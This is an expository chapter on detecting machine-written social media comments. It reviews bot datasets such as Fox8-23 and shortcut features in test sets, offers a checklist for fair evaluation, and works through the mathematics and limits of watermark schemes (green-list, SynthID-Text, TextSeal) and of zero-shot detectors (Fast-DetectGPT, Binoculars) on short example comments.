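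Yang and Menczer built the Fox8-23 dataset from bots whose operators had exposed them by accident. While checking accounts that had posted "as an AI language model", they noticed that many of the likely bots linked to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. They collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three, with up to 200 recent tweets from each. For comparison, they took 1,140 human accounts from four older datasets, with tweets from years before ChatGPT.

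Unlike the text in laboratory datasets, these posts come from a real deception, but their labels are less reliable than they look. Macko and colleagues count roughly 170,000 tweets in the machine half of the dataset, and only 1,205 of the bots' tweets reveal their origin. The rest are labelled as machine-written because of the account that posted them, and Yang and Menczer say they can't guarantee that a model wrote everything. On average, 38% of a bot's posts were retweets or quotes, which contain other people's words, so anyone testing a text detector has to remove the retweets first, as Yang and Menczer did.

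Tweets whose text reveals that a machine wrote them are also an odd sample. In 81% of them, ChatGPT is refusing to write something harmful, and a keyword search would find these tweets without a detector.

The bot and human halves of Fox8-23 also differ in subject and date. The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency in 2023, while the human accounts came from general collections, one of them built around the 2018 US midterm elections. A classifier trained and tested on this dataset could therefore score well by detecting the word "blockchain". Trokhymovych and colleagues avoid this problem by using Fox8-23 only to test detectors trained on other data. They add that the bots' operators were careless and the models old, so detectors that do well on this dataset may not do as well on today's bots.

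### How shortcuts get into a test set

A shortcut is a feature that separates human from machine texts because of how researchers collected them. Detectors trained on those texts learn the shortcut and score higher without learning anything about authorship.

The clearest measurements come from scientific abstracts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that in two widely used collections every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine ones. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while the models had returned unbroken text. Checking only for a double space classified one collection with 99% accuracy. Voznyuk and Grabovoy then re-wrapped the machine abstracts to look like the human ones without changing a word. This reversed 42 to 58% of one public detector's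 correct decisions, after subtracting the effect of a similar edit that imitated machine formatting.

Comments have no line wrapping to speak of, but they have other traces of this kind. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested how much of a detector's score such traces can explain. They took 3,000 posts about nine disasters, including Hurricane Harvey and the 2013 haze in Singapore, and made a set of 12,000 texts with four versions of each post:

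- the original human post;
- the same post after a model had corrected only its spelling, grammar and punctuation;
- a new post that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model wrote from a list of facts taken from the original, such as the place, the magnitude and the number of deaths;
- the generated post with a short expression of fear, sadness, anger or hope.

The first two count as human and the last two as machine. The fact list stops the model from copying the person's phrasing, but the corrected human post and the generated post were still identical by chance in 7% of cases, usually because the message was short. Any detector must get one of each such pair wrong, as with two copies of comment D ("Great point! I totally agree with this 🙌").

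Existing detectors did little better than guessing on these posts. Zhou and Zhan trained a simple classifier on top of one of these detectors, using posts about other disasters. It reached an AUC of 0.817. To check this result, they counted a few surface features in each version.

| Feature | Original | Corrected | Generated | Generated, with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "RT" with no user name after it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
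| Mention of another user | 42.8% | 43.0% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Hashtag | 46.0% | 46.3% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Link | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Long dash | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 21.3% |
| Average length in words | 15.3 | 15.3 | 12.8 | 17.3 |

The first row is a side effect of cleaning the data. "RT" marks a retweet and normally comes before a user name. The researchers deleted user names that the model had invented but left the "RT". The long dashes came from the step that added emotion.

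A classifier that used only these six features and the character count reached an AUC of 0.784 at telling the original posts from the generated ones. The classifier trained on the detector reached only 0.733. When Zhou and Zhan deleted the links, mentions, hashtags, retweet markers and long dashes and retrained the second classifier, its AUC fell to 0.594, a loss of about 60% of its advantage over guessing.

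Neither 0.733 nor 0.594 measures the effect of authorship alone. Models do use hashtags and mentions differently from people, so deleting them can remove evidence of authorship along with accidental differences. The deletions also did not equalize comment length. Still, the drop between the two figures is large enough that readers need the AUC of the surface features alone to interpret an AUC on a new dataset.

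Length is the most common shortcut for detectors in social media data. In MultiSocial, the human texts average 12.8 words, GPT-3.5's 20.7 and Gemini's 71.1, while those of OPT-IML, an older open model, average only 8.8. A detector that flagged long posts would catch Gemini's texts but miss OPT-IML's. Macko and colleagues kept Gemini's texts out of the training data, partly for this reason. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a stricter remedy, cutting both texts in each pair to the same number of tokens, and applies it mainly to human texts of at least 200 words. In comments, the same cut could remove half the message.

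Trokhymovych and colleagues asked for imitations that matched the real messages in length. The imitations averaged 136 characters and the real messages 156. Links still helped tell the two apart, appearing in 4.2% of the real messages and 0.6% of the imitations. The researchers also replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in the imitations with plain ones, unless the person being imitated had used them before. The cleaned data suits a test of careful impostors, but it understates how easy it is to catch people who paste straight from a chatbot, because they leave such characters in.

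Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test parts doesn't expose any of this, because both parts contain the shortcut. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that classifiers for fake news and sarcasm relied on text length in several languages, including Urdu. It recommends testing on held-out texts from the same source, then on a different dataset, then with length held constant.

### What language filters discard

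Building a multilingual dataset requires identifying the language of each post, and the software for this is unreliable on informal writing. Macko and colleagues first used a fast identifier, which sorted their posts into 176 languages, but found it too noisy for short, ungrammatical messages. After excluding posts under three words, they ran four identifiers for the final selection and kept a post only if two agreed with high confidence or three agreed with lower confidence.

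Their own figures suggest that language identification software handles slang poorly. The fast identifier classified 22.8% of GPT-3.5's social media posts as being in a different language from the original, compared with under 1% of its news articles. They suspect that GPT-3.5 imitated the slang and loose grammar of the original posts better than the other models did, and that this caused the identifier's errors.

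Trokhymovych and colleagues filtered more strictly. They dropped a pair if the identifier detected no language for either message, detected one outside their 17, or detected different languages for the two messages. They note that very short messages and those made mostly of emoticons often get no language label. Four imitations of each of the 73,521 real messages would make 294,084 pairs, so about 10% are missing, and the language filter probably accounts for most of them. A message that lost all four pairs would not be counted in either number, so the true loss may be higher.

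Language identifiers and machine-text detectors fail on largely the same posts, because respelling, dialect grammar, mixed languages and very short length interfere with both. A filter that drops comments such as B (African American English) and C (Hindi mixed with English) therefore makes the test easier than real use.

Filtering test comments by language can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of 900 comments in standard language and 20% of 100 comments in dialect or mixed languages. Its false alarm rate is 29 in 1,000, or 2.9%. If a language filter first removes 80 of the 100 harder comments, the rate falls to 13 in 920, or 1.4%. The detector is the same, and a platform that uses it will still apply it to the people who wrote the 80 removed comments.

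None of the five datasets labels dialect or code-mixing, so researchers cannot use their labels to compute separate error rates for dialectal or code-mixed comments.

- **English.** African American English, Indian English, Nigerian English and Pidgin, and Singapore's Singlish are at best scattered through the English texts.
- **Other languages with strong regional forms.** MultiSocial puts all Arabic under one label, although everyday Arabic in Morocco, Egypt and the Gulf differs greatly. Trokhymovych and colleagues collected Spanish from Spain and Chile and Portuguese from Portugal and Brazil, but report one result per language.
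- **Code-mixing.** Hindi with English, Spanish with English and Tagalog with English have no category, and neither does Arabic in Latin letters with French or English mixed in.
- **Whole languages.** Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Turkish, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Swahili are in neither of the two large multilingual sets.

An authorship label doesn't help much if few texts have it. MultiSocial has 219 test texts in Scottish Gaelic, and with seven machine versions for each human post, only about 27 of them can be human. Wrongly flagging just one of those 27 as machine-written gives a false alarm rate of 3.7%.

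Many of the test comments needed for African American English already exist. Blodgett and colleagues collected the human tweets, and Dunlap and McCoy had three models write tweets in the dialect. A test combining the two sets would need to match the tweets by subject, and its human tweets would date from 2013.

### A checklist for a fair test set

1. Record the evidence for every label, whether the researchers generated the text, the operator admitted to it or someone judged the account. Report results for each group separately.
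2. Take most human comments from before November 2022. Add a smaller set that recruited people write under supervision, so that current slang is represented.
3. Generate machine comments for the same discussions, with several current models. Include replies written from scratch, rewritten human comments and imitations of particular users, and ask for dialect or mixed languages wherever the human comments have them.
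4. Run the same cleaning program on both halves, then compare their spacing, quotation marks, dashes, links and mentions. Keep an uncleaned copy for measuring how easy it is to catch people who paste without editing.
5. Train a classifier on surface features alone and publish its AUC beside the detector's. If the two are close, the dataset needs repair before anyone relies on the detector's score.
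6. Keep all comments by one person, about one event, or derived from one original on the same side of the split between training and test data. Then repeat the test on a dataset that someone else built.
7. Keep comments of one or two words, and report results by length.
8. Count the texts that appear in both halves, since no detector can label them all correctly.
9. Use language identifiers to sort comments and never to discard them. Ask speakers to label the ones on which the software disagrees.
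10. Collect at least 1,000 human comments for each dialect or language mixture. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that yields about ten false alarms, which is enough for a rough estimate.

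## Checking a comment for a watermark

A watermark test checks a comment only for the pattern that the operator's secret key produces. Someone without the key can match the pattern only by chance, whatever their dialect or spelling. In principle, the person who wrote comment B ("he been told yall that, ion know why folks still arguing") is therefore no more likely to be falsely flagged than a journalist. The other three kinds of detector don't offer this protection. But a model makes few word choices in a short comment, so it has little room to embed the watermark.

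### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that later researchers routinely use as a point of comparison. For each new token, the software that runs the model does the following:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator. The same token and key always produce the same random numbers.
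2. With these numbers, it splits the model's vocabulary, often 50,000 tokens or more, into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the tokens, γ.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It picks a token from the adjusted probabilities and returns to step 1.

In their opening example, γ is 0.25 and δ is 2. Adding 2 to a token's raw score multiplies its weight by e², about 7.4. If the green tokens together have a 25% chance of being chosen next, the boost raises that to 71%. The boost does much less when one continuation is nearly certain. Suppose "advance" is red and has a 99% probability after "thanks in", while all the green tokens together have 0.25%. The boost raises the green tokens to only 1.8%, and the model still writes "advance" 97% of the time.

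Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried forbidding red tokens altogether. This makes the mark very easy to find, but the model can't write "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" is red.

The tester needs the text and the key but not the model. A program rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If g of the T tokens are green, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

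The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the bottom is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which on a normal curve happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. In their 36-token example, 28 tokens are green and chance would give 9, so z is about 7.3.

### From 200 tokens to 20

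To reach z = 4, a text of T tokens needs a green-token share of γ + 4√(γ(1 − γ)/T). With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens needs 75 green ones, or 37.5%. A text of 20 tokens needs 13, or 65%.

The normal curve is also a poor guide to short texts. Each token of an unmarked text is green with probability γ, so the exact chance of g or more green tokens is a binomial sum:

P = Σ C(T, k) γᵏ (1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ᵏ, for k from g to T.

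At γ = 0.25, the green count has a longer tail on the high side than the normal curve allows for. The exact chance of 13 or more green tokens out of 20 in unwatermarked text is about 1.8 in 10,000, ten times the normal-curve estimate. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also reports that z-scores produce more false positives than expected. Computing the exact chance avoids this problem.

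The table shows the exact chance of a false alarm at z = 4 for several text lengths. The last two columns show how often the tester would catch a watermarked text if the watermark made 50% or 70% of the text's tokens green on average.

| Tokens scored | Green tokens needed | False-alarm chance | Detection rate at 50% green | Detection rate at 70% green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 (80%) | 4.2 in 10,000 | 5% | 38% |
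| 20 | 13 (65%) | 1.8 in 10,000 | 13% | 77% |
| 50 | 25 (50%) | 1.2 in 10,000 | 56% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 43 (43%) | 0.6 in 10,000 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 75 (37.5%) | 0.6 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A mark that the tester almost never misses in 200 tokens can therefore go unnoticed in most comments. If a moderator uses a more lenient threshold, accepting a false-positive rate of up to 1%, 11 green tokens out of 20 are enough to flag a comment, and the actual false-positive rate is 0.4%. The detection rate rises to 41% for the weaker mark and 95% for the stronger one, but the moderator would also falsely flag about 4,000 of every million human comments.

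The tester also cannot score the first token of any comment, because that token's green list depends on the token before it, which was in the prompt.

### Why stock phrases are hard to mark

Whether a watermark makes 50% or 70% of the tokens green depends on how much choice the model has at each step. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure this choice with what they call spike entropy. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, their result says that the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.71 × S, where S is the average over all positions of

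Σ p / (1 + 1.84p),

summed over the probabilities p of the possible next tokens. If one token is certain, the guaranteed green share is 25%, the same as in unmarked text. With two equally likely tokens it is 37%, with four it is 49%, and with ten it is 60%. It approaches 71% only when the choice is almost unlimited. The 50% column in the table therefore corresponds to roughly four equally good words at every step.

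In their experiment, a small open model, OPT-1.3B, continued news stories for 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and they detected the watermark in 98.4% of the results. After excluding the quarter of texts with the lowest spike entropy, they detected it in all the rest. The texts they missed were typically passages the model had memorized.

Comment D ("Great point! I totally agree with this 🙌") has about nine tokens, and a model would have little choice in any of them. After "I totally", it will nearly always write "agree", and after that, "with".

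A second problem with stock phrases is that the test will flag either every copy of comment D or none, because the colour of each token depends only on the key and the token before it. Eight of the comment's tokens can be scored, and seven of them must be green to reach z = 4. A phrase of this length has about a 4 in 10,000 chance of doing so by luck. Among 100,000 different stock phrases of this length, we should expect about 38 that the test flags every time a person types them.

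Repetition within a comment causes a similar error. If someone types "no" seven times in a row, and "no" happens to be green after "no", all six scored tokens are green and z is 4.2. This will happen under one key in four. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the problem with "Barack Obama" and suggest counting each repeated pair only once, which would leave this comment with a single scored token. Comments often contain such repetition, including typed laughter, so a tester who skips this step will falsely accuse some people of using a machine.

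### SynthID-Text and its tournament

Google's SynthID-Text changes only how the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, without raising the scores of favoured tokens (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

1. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to make a random seed.
2. The seed determines a series of scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 functions.
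3. The software draws a large set of candidates from the model's probabilities. A likely token can appear many times in the set.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher value under the first function wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners meet in a second round under the second function, and so on. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

With 30 rounds, the set would contain about a billion candidates, but software can compute the outcome without drawing each one.

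To test a text, a program rebuilds the seeds and averages the values that the functions give its tokens. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages more. The size of the difference again depends on how much choice the model has for the next token. In a first-round match, the chance that at least one candidate has a 1 is 3/4 if the two candidates are different tokens and 1/2 if they are the same. The winner's average value is therefore 0.75 − 0.25c, where c is the chance that two draws give the same token. When the next word is nearly certain, c is close to 1 and the average stays close to 0.5. Each round also reduces the remaining choice, so 30 functions provide much less than 30 times the evidence of one.

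The tournament has the advantage of preserving text quality. With two candidates per match, each token keeps exactly its original probability when averaged over all the random seeds. Dathathri and colleagues tested this on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within the range of chance.

A tester who sees only the comment can score fewer of its tokens here than in the green-list scheme. The seed depends on four earlier tokens, so the comment's first four can't be scored, which leaves about five tokens of comment D.

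Dathathri and colleagues also tested letting the detector leave uncertain texts unclassified. This kept the detection rate at 95% and the false-positive rate at 1% for the texts it classified. A moderator could safely use such a detector on comments, but it would probably leave most of them unclassified.

### The shortest texts tested so far

Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, point out that researchers usually test watermarks on about 200 tokens, although reviews, posts and comments are often much shorter. Their own task is harder than plain detection because their watermark carries a 24-bit message, one of about 16.8 million possible, which could identify the user or session that produced a text.

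Their scheme turns each message into a string of 127 or 200 bits, chosen so that no two strings are similar. As in the green-list scheme, the key and the previous token split the vocabulary in two, but here the halves are equal. The next bit of the string decides which half gets a very strong boost of δ = 6. To read the message, a program recovers one bit per token and looks for the closest string in its codebook. It can compare the strings position by position or by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Janas and colleagues recommend edit distance, because a single inserted word shifts all the later bits and ruins a comparison by position.

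The table shows the percentage of texts from which they recovered the whole message, at a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

| Model | 127 tokens, by position | 127 tokens, edit distance | 200 tokens, by position | 200 tokens, edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.2 | 61.6 | 99.6 | 90.6 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100 | 99.7 |
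| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 96.3 | 76.4 | 100 | 96.7 |

The instruction-tuned models, whose results are clearly worse at 127 tokens, matter more for comments because chat assistants are instruction-tuned. Recovering a whole message is harder than deciding whether a watermark is present, so a yes-or-no test would do better than these figures.

Janas and colleagues conclude that their method suits short comments, but 127 tokens is more than ten times the length of comment D. The scheme can't fit in a comment that short, because even 20 tokens hold only 20 bits, too few to tell 16.8 million messages apart.

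The strong boost also makes the wording less predictable. In 200-token texts by Llama 2 7B, it raised median perplexity from 4.2 to 9.6. A watermark this strong could help a machine-written comment escape a detector that looks for predictable wording.

Every scheme of this type also requires the tester to split the text into tokens again, and the result can differ from the tokens the model produced. Janas and colleagues cite a measurement in which this happened at least once in 33.6% of 200-token texts. They avoid it by checking each token as the model writes. In comments, unusual spellings and emoji might make such mismatches more common, though nobody has reported measuring this.

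### An audit of eleven languages

Most of these tests used English. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested six schemes in English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. The study used base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. For every combination, the researchers generated 500 marked and 500 unmarked texts of 100 to 200 tokens.

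The table gives the mean detection rate (%) across the eleven languages at a 1% false-positive rate. The first figure in each cell is for the base model and the second is for the instruction-tuned model.

| Scheme | How it works | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | The green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 99.2 → 62.6 | 96.9 → 38.9 | 96.5 → 68.9 |
| Unigram | One green list for all positions | 86.8 → 31.1 | 0.0 → 3.7 | 89.8 → 54.6 |
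| XSIR | Green lists that group words by meaning across languages | 78.4 → 26.6 | 76.6 → 8.1 | 21.5 → 4.3 |
| DIP | Adjusts probabilities using a keyed shuffle of the vocabulary | 97.5 → 45.5 | 96.3 → 19.6 | 93.1 → 51.3 |
| EXPEdit | Draws tokens using keyed random numbers | 99.9 → 57.7 | 100 → 22.5 | 99.1 → 49.6 |
| SynthID-Text | Tournament sampling | 100 → 90.5 | 100 → 60.2 | 99.7 → 94.1 |

SynthID-Text was the only scheme with a mean detection rate across languages above 90% on any instruction-tuned model. Its rate in the worst language was 42.2% on Gemma and 78.2% on Mistral. The green-list scheme's rate in its worst language on Mistral was 38.6%.

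The drop between the two figures reflects the change of prompt as well as the change of model, because the base models continued the same sentences in eleven translations, whereas the instruction-tuned models answered prompts that native speakers had written. The 1% false-positive rate was measured on unwatermarked text from the same models, and Nemecek and colleagues did not test whether it would be the same for human comments.

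Nemecek and colleagues set the threshold in two ways. A shared threshold allows 1% false positives across the unmarked texts of all languages combined, as a platform with one detector would do. Separate thresholds allow 1% within each language.

A shared threshold can miss text that carries a good watermark. For Unigram on the base version of Gemma, the shared threshold caught no marked text, although the AUC was 0.986. Separate thresholds raised the mean detection rate to 79.9%. The shared threshold failed because some unmarked text in the wrong language scored very high, which raised the threshold to 14.14. When the researchers kept only texts in the requested language, the threshold fell to 4.53 and the detection rate rose to 98.7%.

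Using a separate threshold for each language can also lower a language's detection rate. For the green-list scheme on instruction-tuned Mistral, the rate fell by 25 percentage points for French and rose by 11 for English. More than 1% of the unmarked French texts must have scored above the shared threshold, so that threshold gave French a higher detection rate partly by allowing more false alarms.

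Nemecek and colleagues attribute most of the drop in detection on instruction-tuned models to calibration, meaning badly placed thresholds, but their figures only partly support this. Separate thresholds raised the green-list scheme's detection rate on Mistral from 62.6% to 63.2% and slightly lowered SynthID-Text's on Gemma. The gain exceeded 10 points in only three of the 18 combinations. In most of the others, marked and unmarked scores overlapped too much for any threshold to give a high detection rate at 1% false positives.

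Separate thresholds are also harder to use on comments that don't fit a single language label. For comment C ("bhai update ke baad phone itna slow ho gaya, kya karu"), a platform would have to choose between the Hindi and English thresholds, neither of which was set using text that mixes the two.

Nemecek and colleagues grouped the languages into eight families and calculated how much of the inequality in detection lay between families rather than within them. For the instruction-tuned models, the share was 88%, but six of the families contain only one language, so even a random grouping with the same family sizes gives about 70%. The result was still statistically significant when compared with all 4,620 possible groupings of those sizes, as was the 89% for the base models.

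They explain this by the fact that a watermark exists only in a model's choices, so it depends on how well the model handles the language. In the base models, detection was better where the model kept to the language of the prompt. This alone accounted for 41 to 60% of the variation in detection for the green-list scheme, SynthID-Text and DIP. For EXPEdit, the number of tokens a language needs per sentence accounted for 83%. Related languages tend to be similar in both respects, since they share vocabulary and word pieces.

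For the instruction-tuned models, these factors explained almost nothing for five of the six schemes. Larger models may not help either. In a trial with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the median change in the detection rate for the worst language was −1 percentage point.

No language was worst in every test, and English did not always have the highest detection rate. XSIR on the base version of Qwen detected 82% of Hindi texts and 17% of English ones. A platform would have to test its own combination of model, scheme and language. Nemecek and colleagues note that the same method would work for dialects, which their audit does not cover.

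### TextSeal, MirrorMark and the dispute over entropy

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a watermark from Meta. The software uses a key to give every possible next token a random number R between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This preserves the model's probabilities on average, but with a single key the same prompt would always produce the same answer, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys.

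To test it in several languages, they had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answer 6,000 questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. The watermarked answers averaged 150 tokens. They detected 63.3% of these at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the audit. That figure pools all five languages, and a third of the questions were in English, so it doesn't show how much detection varied by language. Judges with native-level fluency compared the watermarked and unmarked answers and had no preference in 79% of cases.

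TextSeal's detector uses a small language model to estimate where the generating model had several plausible next tokens, and it gives more weight to the tokens chosen there. In tests on English answers, this lowered the typical chance of a false alarm from about 160 in 10 million to 6 in 10 million. But weighting can't make up for a comment that contains few such tokens, and when the detector searches longer documents for marked passages, it uses windows of at least 50 tokens by default.

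In *MirrorMark*, Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues (2026) describe another way to hide a message in a text without changing the model's probabilities. It works with either SynthID's tournament or the sampling rule that TextSeal builds on. In 300-token continuations of English news stories, generated by Llama 2 7B, they hid a 36-bit message and detected 99.2 to 100% of the watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate. Results on news text of this length are little evidence of how well the method works on a short reply in any language.

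Researchers agree that lower entropy means a weaker watermark. Sander and colleagues report that, under the sampling rule they build on, unmarked text of T tokens has an expected score of T, and marked text has an expected score of at least T + 0.64H, where H is the entropy of the whole text. Researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning raises or lowers entropy. Janas and colleagues attribute their poor results on instruction-tuned models to low entropy, and Dathathri and colleagues also say that training on human feedback can reduce it. Nemecek and colleagues say that their instruction-tuned models had higher entropy when answering native speakers' prompts, which pushed the scores of marked and unmarked text closer together.

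The low-entropy explanation fits the evidence better. By the formula, higher entropy should have strengthened the marks, but the audit found them weaker. The audit's measurements of text quality also support this explanation. With the base models, SynthID-Text changed the perplexity of the output by a factor of more than three. With instruction-tuned Gemma, where its detection rate was only 60.2%, the change was about 7%. When a watermark hardly alters the text, the model probably had few plausible words to choose from. To settle the question, researchers would need to give both versions of a model the same prompts and measure the entropy directly.

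On either account, the practical result for a moderator is that these watermarks are weakest in the kind of model most people use to write comments.

### Which comments a watermark can reach

Google is the clearest example of a provider that watermarks text. In May 2024, it announced it was bringing SynthID's text watermark to key products, and in October Dathathri and colleagues confirmed that it was watermarking responses in Gemini and Gemini Advanced. They describe this as the first large-scale use of a text watermark of this kind. In 2026, Sander and colleagues still list SynthID as deployed in Gemini. Meta has published the code for its TextSeal watermark, so other developers can add it to their own systems.

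Watermarks appear only in text from models whose operators apply them. Laws can require providers to mark their output, but Dathathri and colleagues note that this is difficult to enforce for open models that people run themselves. Someone running a network of bots can fine-tune these models cheaply, as Dawkins and colleagues did with tweets.

The tester also needs the right key for each provider. Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that the operator can either publish the detection method, so that a platform can run it, or keep it private and answer queries through an online service. Publishing it would also help people who want to remove the mark, because they could keep editing a comment until the mark was no longer detectable. With a private key, moderators depend on each provider to test comments.

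A watermark test misses machine-written comments from models without a watermark, and it can miss short comments from models with one. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of the machine-written comments on a platform come from a watermarked model and the test catches 40% of those, it catches 12% of all machine-written comments. A comment with no detected watermark may come from a person, an unwatermarked model, or a watermarked model that wrote too little text for the test to detect the watermark. Translating or rewriting a watermarked text replaces many of its tokens and can remove much of the signal.

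A positive result is much stronger evidence if the tester computes the exact chance and handles repetition and stock phrases. Even then, it is evidence only about the wording, so the German expert's translated answer would carry the mark too. Dathathri and colleagues also list "spoofing" as a known attack, in which someone makes text that the model didn't write appear to carry its mark. An attacker could use this to get a real person's comments removed.

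Tests on real comments are scarce. These experiments used news continuations, answers to questions, encyclopedia-style passages and product reviews, nearly all of them 100 tokens or longer. Even the review and social-post prompts that Janas and colleagues used produced texts that their automated judge often flagged as generic marketing copy. This section's detection rates for 10 or 20 tokens are calculations that assume every token offers the same amount of choice. In a real comment, the model may have an open choice at only one or two tokens, while several others are nearly fixed. A useful experiment would have a watermarked model write replies of 10 to 50 tokens for a test set that meets the earlier checklist, then run the watermark test on the whole set.

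## Scoring a comment by how predictable its words are

Unlike a watermark test, a zero-shot detector needs no help from the company behind the generating model. It relies on language models' tendency to choose words that other language models also rate as likely. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) attributes this tendency to training. A model learns what people in general write next, whereas an individual chooses words to fit a meaning and a situation, and those words are often unlikely.

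### Likelihood and its weakness

The log-likelihood of a comment is the sum of the log probabilities that a scoring model gives its tokens. Dividing it by the number of tokens N and reversing the sign gives the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier (log PPL). The oldest zero-shot detectors flag texts with low perplexity.

Scoring by predictability fails when an unusual request leads a model to write unusual text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. When asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, GPT-4 wrote text with a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine texts. The detector scores the text without the request, which would have made the pairing of "capybara" and "astrophysicist" predictable. Asking a model for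 a slangy comment could have the same effect. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars therefore compare how surprising a text's words are with the level expected at the same positions if a model had been writing.

### Fast-DetectGPT

Fast-DetectGPT uses a scoring model p and a sampling model q, which can be the same model.

1. Both models read the text once. At each position, each gives a probability to every token v that could come next.
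2. The detector works out the average log-probability that p gives to tokens drawn from q: μ = Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary.
3. It also works out how much that log-probability varies: σ² = Σ q(v) (log p(v))² − μ².
4. It adds up the values for all positions and computes

d = (Σ log p(actual token) − Σ μ) / √(Σ σ²).

The score d measures how many standard deviations the text's log-likelihood is above the average for tokens that the sampling model would draw. In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine-written passages typically scored about 3 and human ones about 0. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses this score, was more accurate and 340 times faster than DetectGPT, an older method that had to rewrite each text about a hundred times and score every version.

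### Binoculars

Binoculars uses the same ingredients but takes a ratio. Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another:

log X-PPL = −(1/N) × Σ Σ q(v) log p(v),

where the inner sum runs over the vocabulary and the outer one over positions. The score is

B = log PPL / log X-PPL.

By default, p is Falcon-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and q is its base version, Falcon-7B. The two models must split text into the same tokens. Text that scores below 0.901 is classified as machine-written. The capybara text scored 0.73, because its words were surprising but a model writing at the same positions would have produced surprising words too.

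When both methods use the same p and q, the denominator of B is −μ, where μ is Fast-DetectGPT's average, so d is above 0 exactly when B is below 1. The methods differ mainly in how far a text's score must be from those values before the text is flagged.

Both work well on long texts. Hans and colleagues detected over 90% of ChatGPT's news stories, fiction and student essays at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Fast-DetectGPT detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false-positive rate of 1%.

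### Scoring comments A and D

The probabilities below are invented, and one model serves as both p and q. The first word of each comment has no score because nothing comes before it.

Suppose the model assigns the word after "I totally" in comment D a probability of 0.90 of being "agree", 0.06 of being "understand" and 0.04 of being "get". The surprise of "agree", the word that appears, is −log 0.90, or about 0.11. The expected surprise is 0.90 × 0.11 + 0.06 × 2.81 + 0.04 × 3.22, or about 0.4. The table lists both quantities for every scored token.

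| Comment A | Probability | Surprise | Expected | Comment D | Probability | Surprise | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| this | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.4 | point | 0.20 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| album | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.2 | ! | 0.40 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| slaps | 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.8 | I | 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| fr | 0.02 | 3.9 | 2.6 | totally | 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| , | 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.2 | agree | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| no | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.6 | with | 0.50 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
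| skips | 0.10 | 2.3 | 3.0 | this | 0.20 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 😭 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 🙌 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| **Total** | | **28.3** | **24.4** | **Total** | | **13.2** | **15.4** |

Suppose also that the variances add up to 16 for comment A and 12 for comment D. The scores are then as follows.

| Measure | Comment A | Comment D |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | exp(28.3 / 8) = 34 | exp(13.2 / 8) = 5.2 |
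| Fast-DetectGPT | (24.4 − 28.3) / 4 = −1.0 | (15.4 − 13.2) / 3.5 = 0.6 |
| Binoculars | 28.3 / 24.4 = 1.16 | 13.2 / 15.4 = 0.86 |

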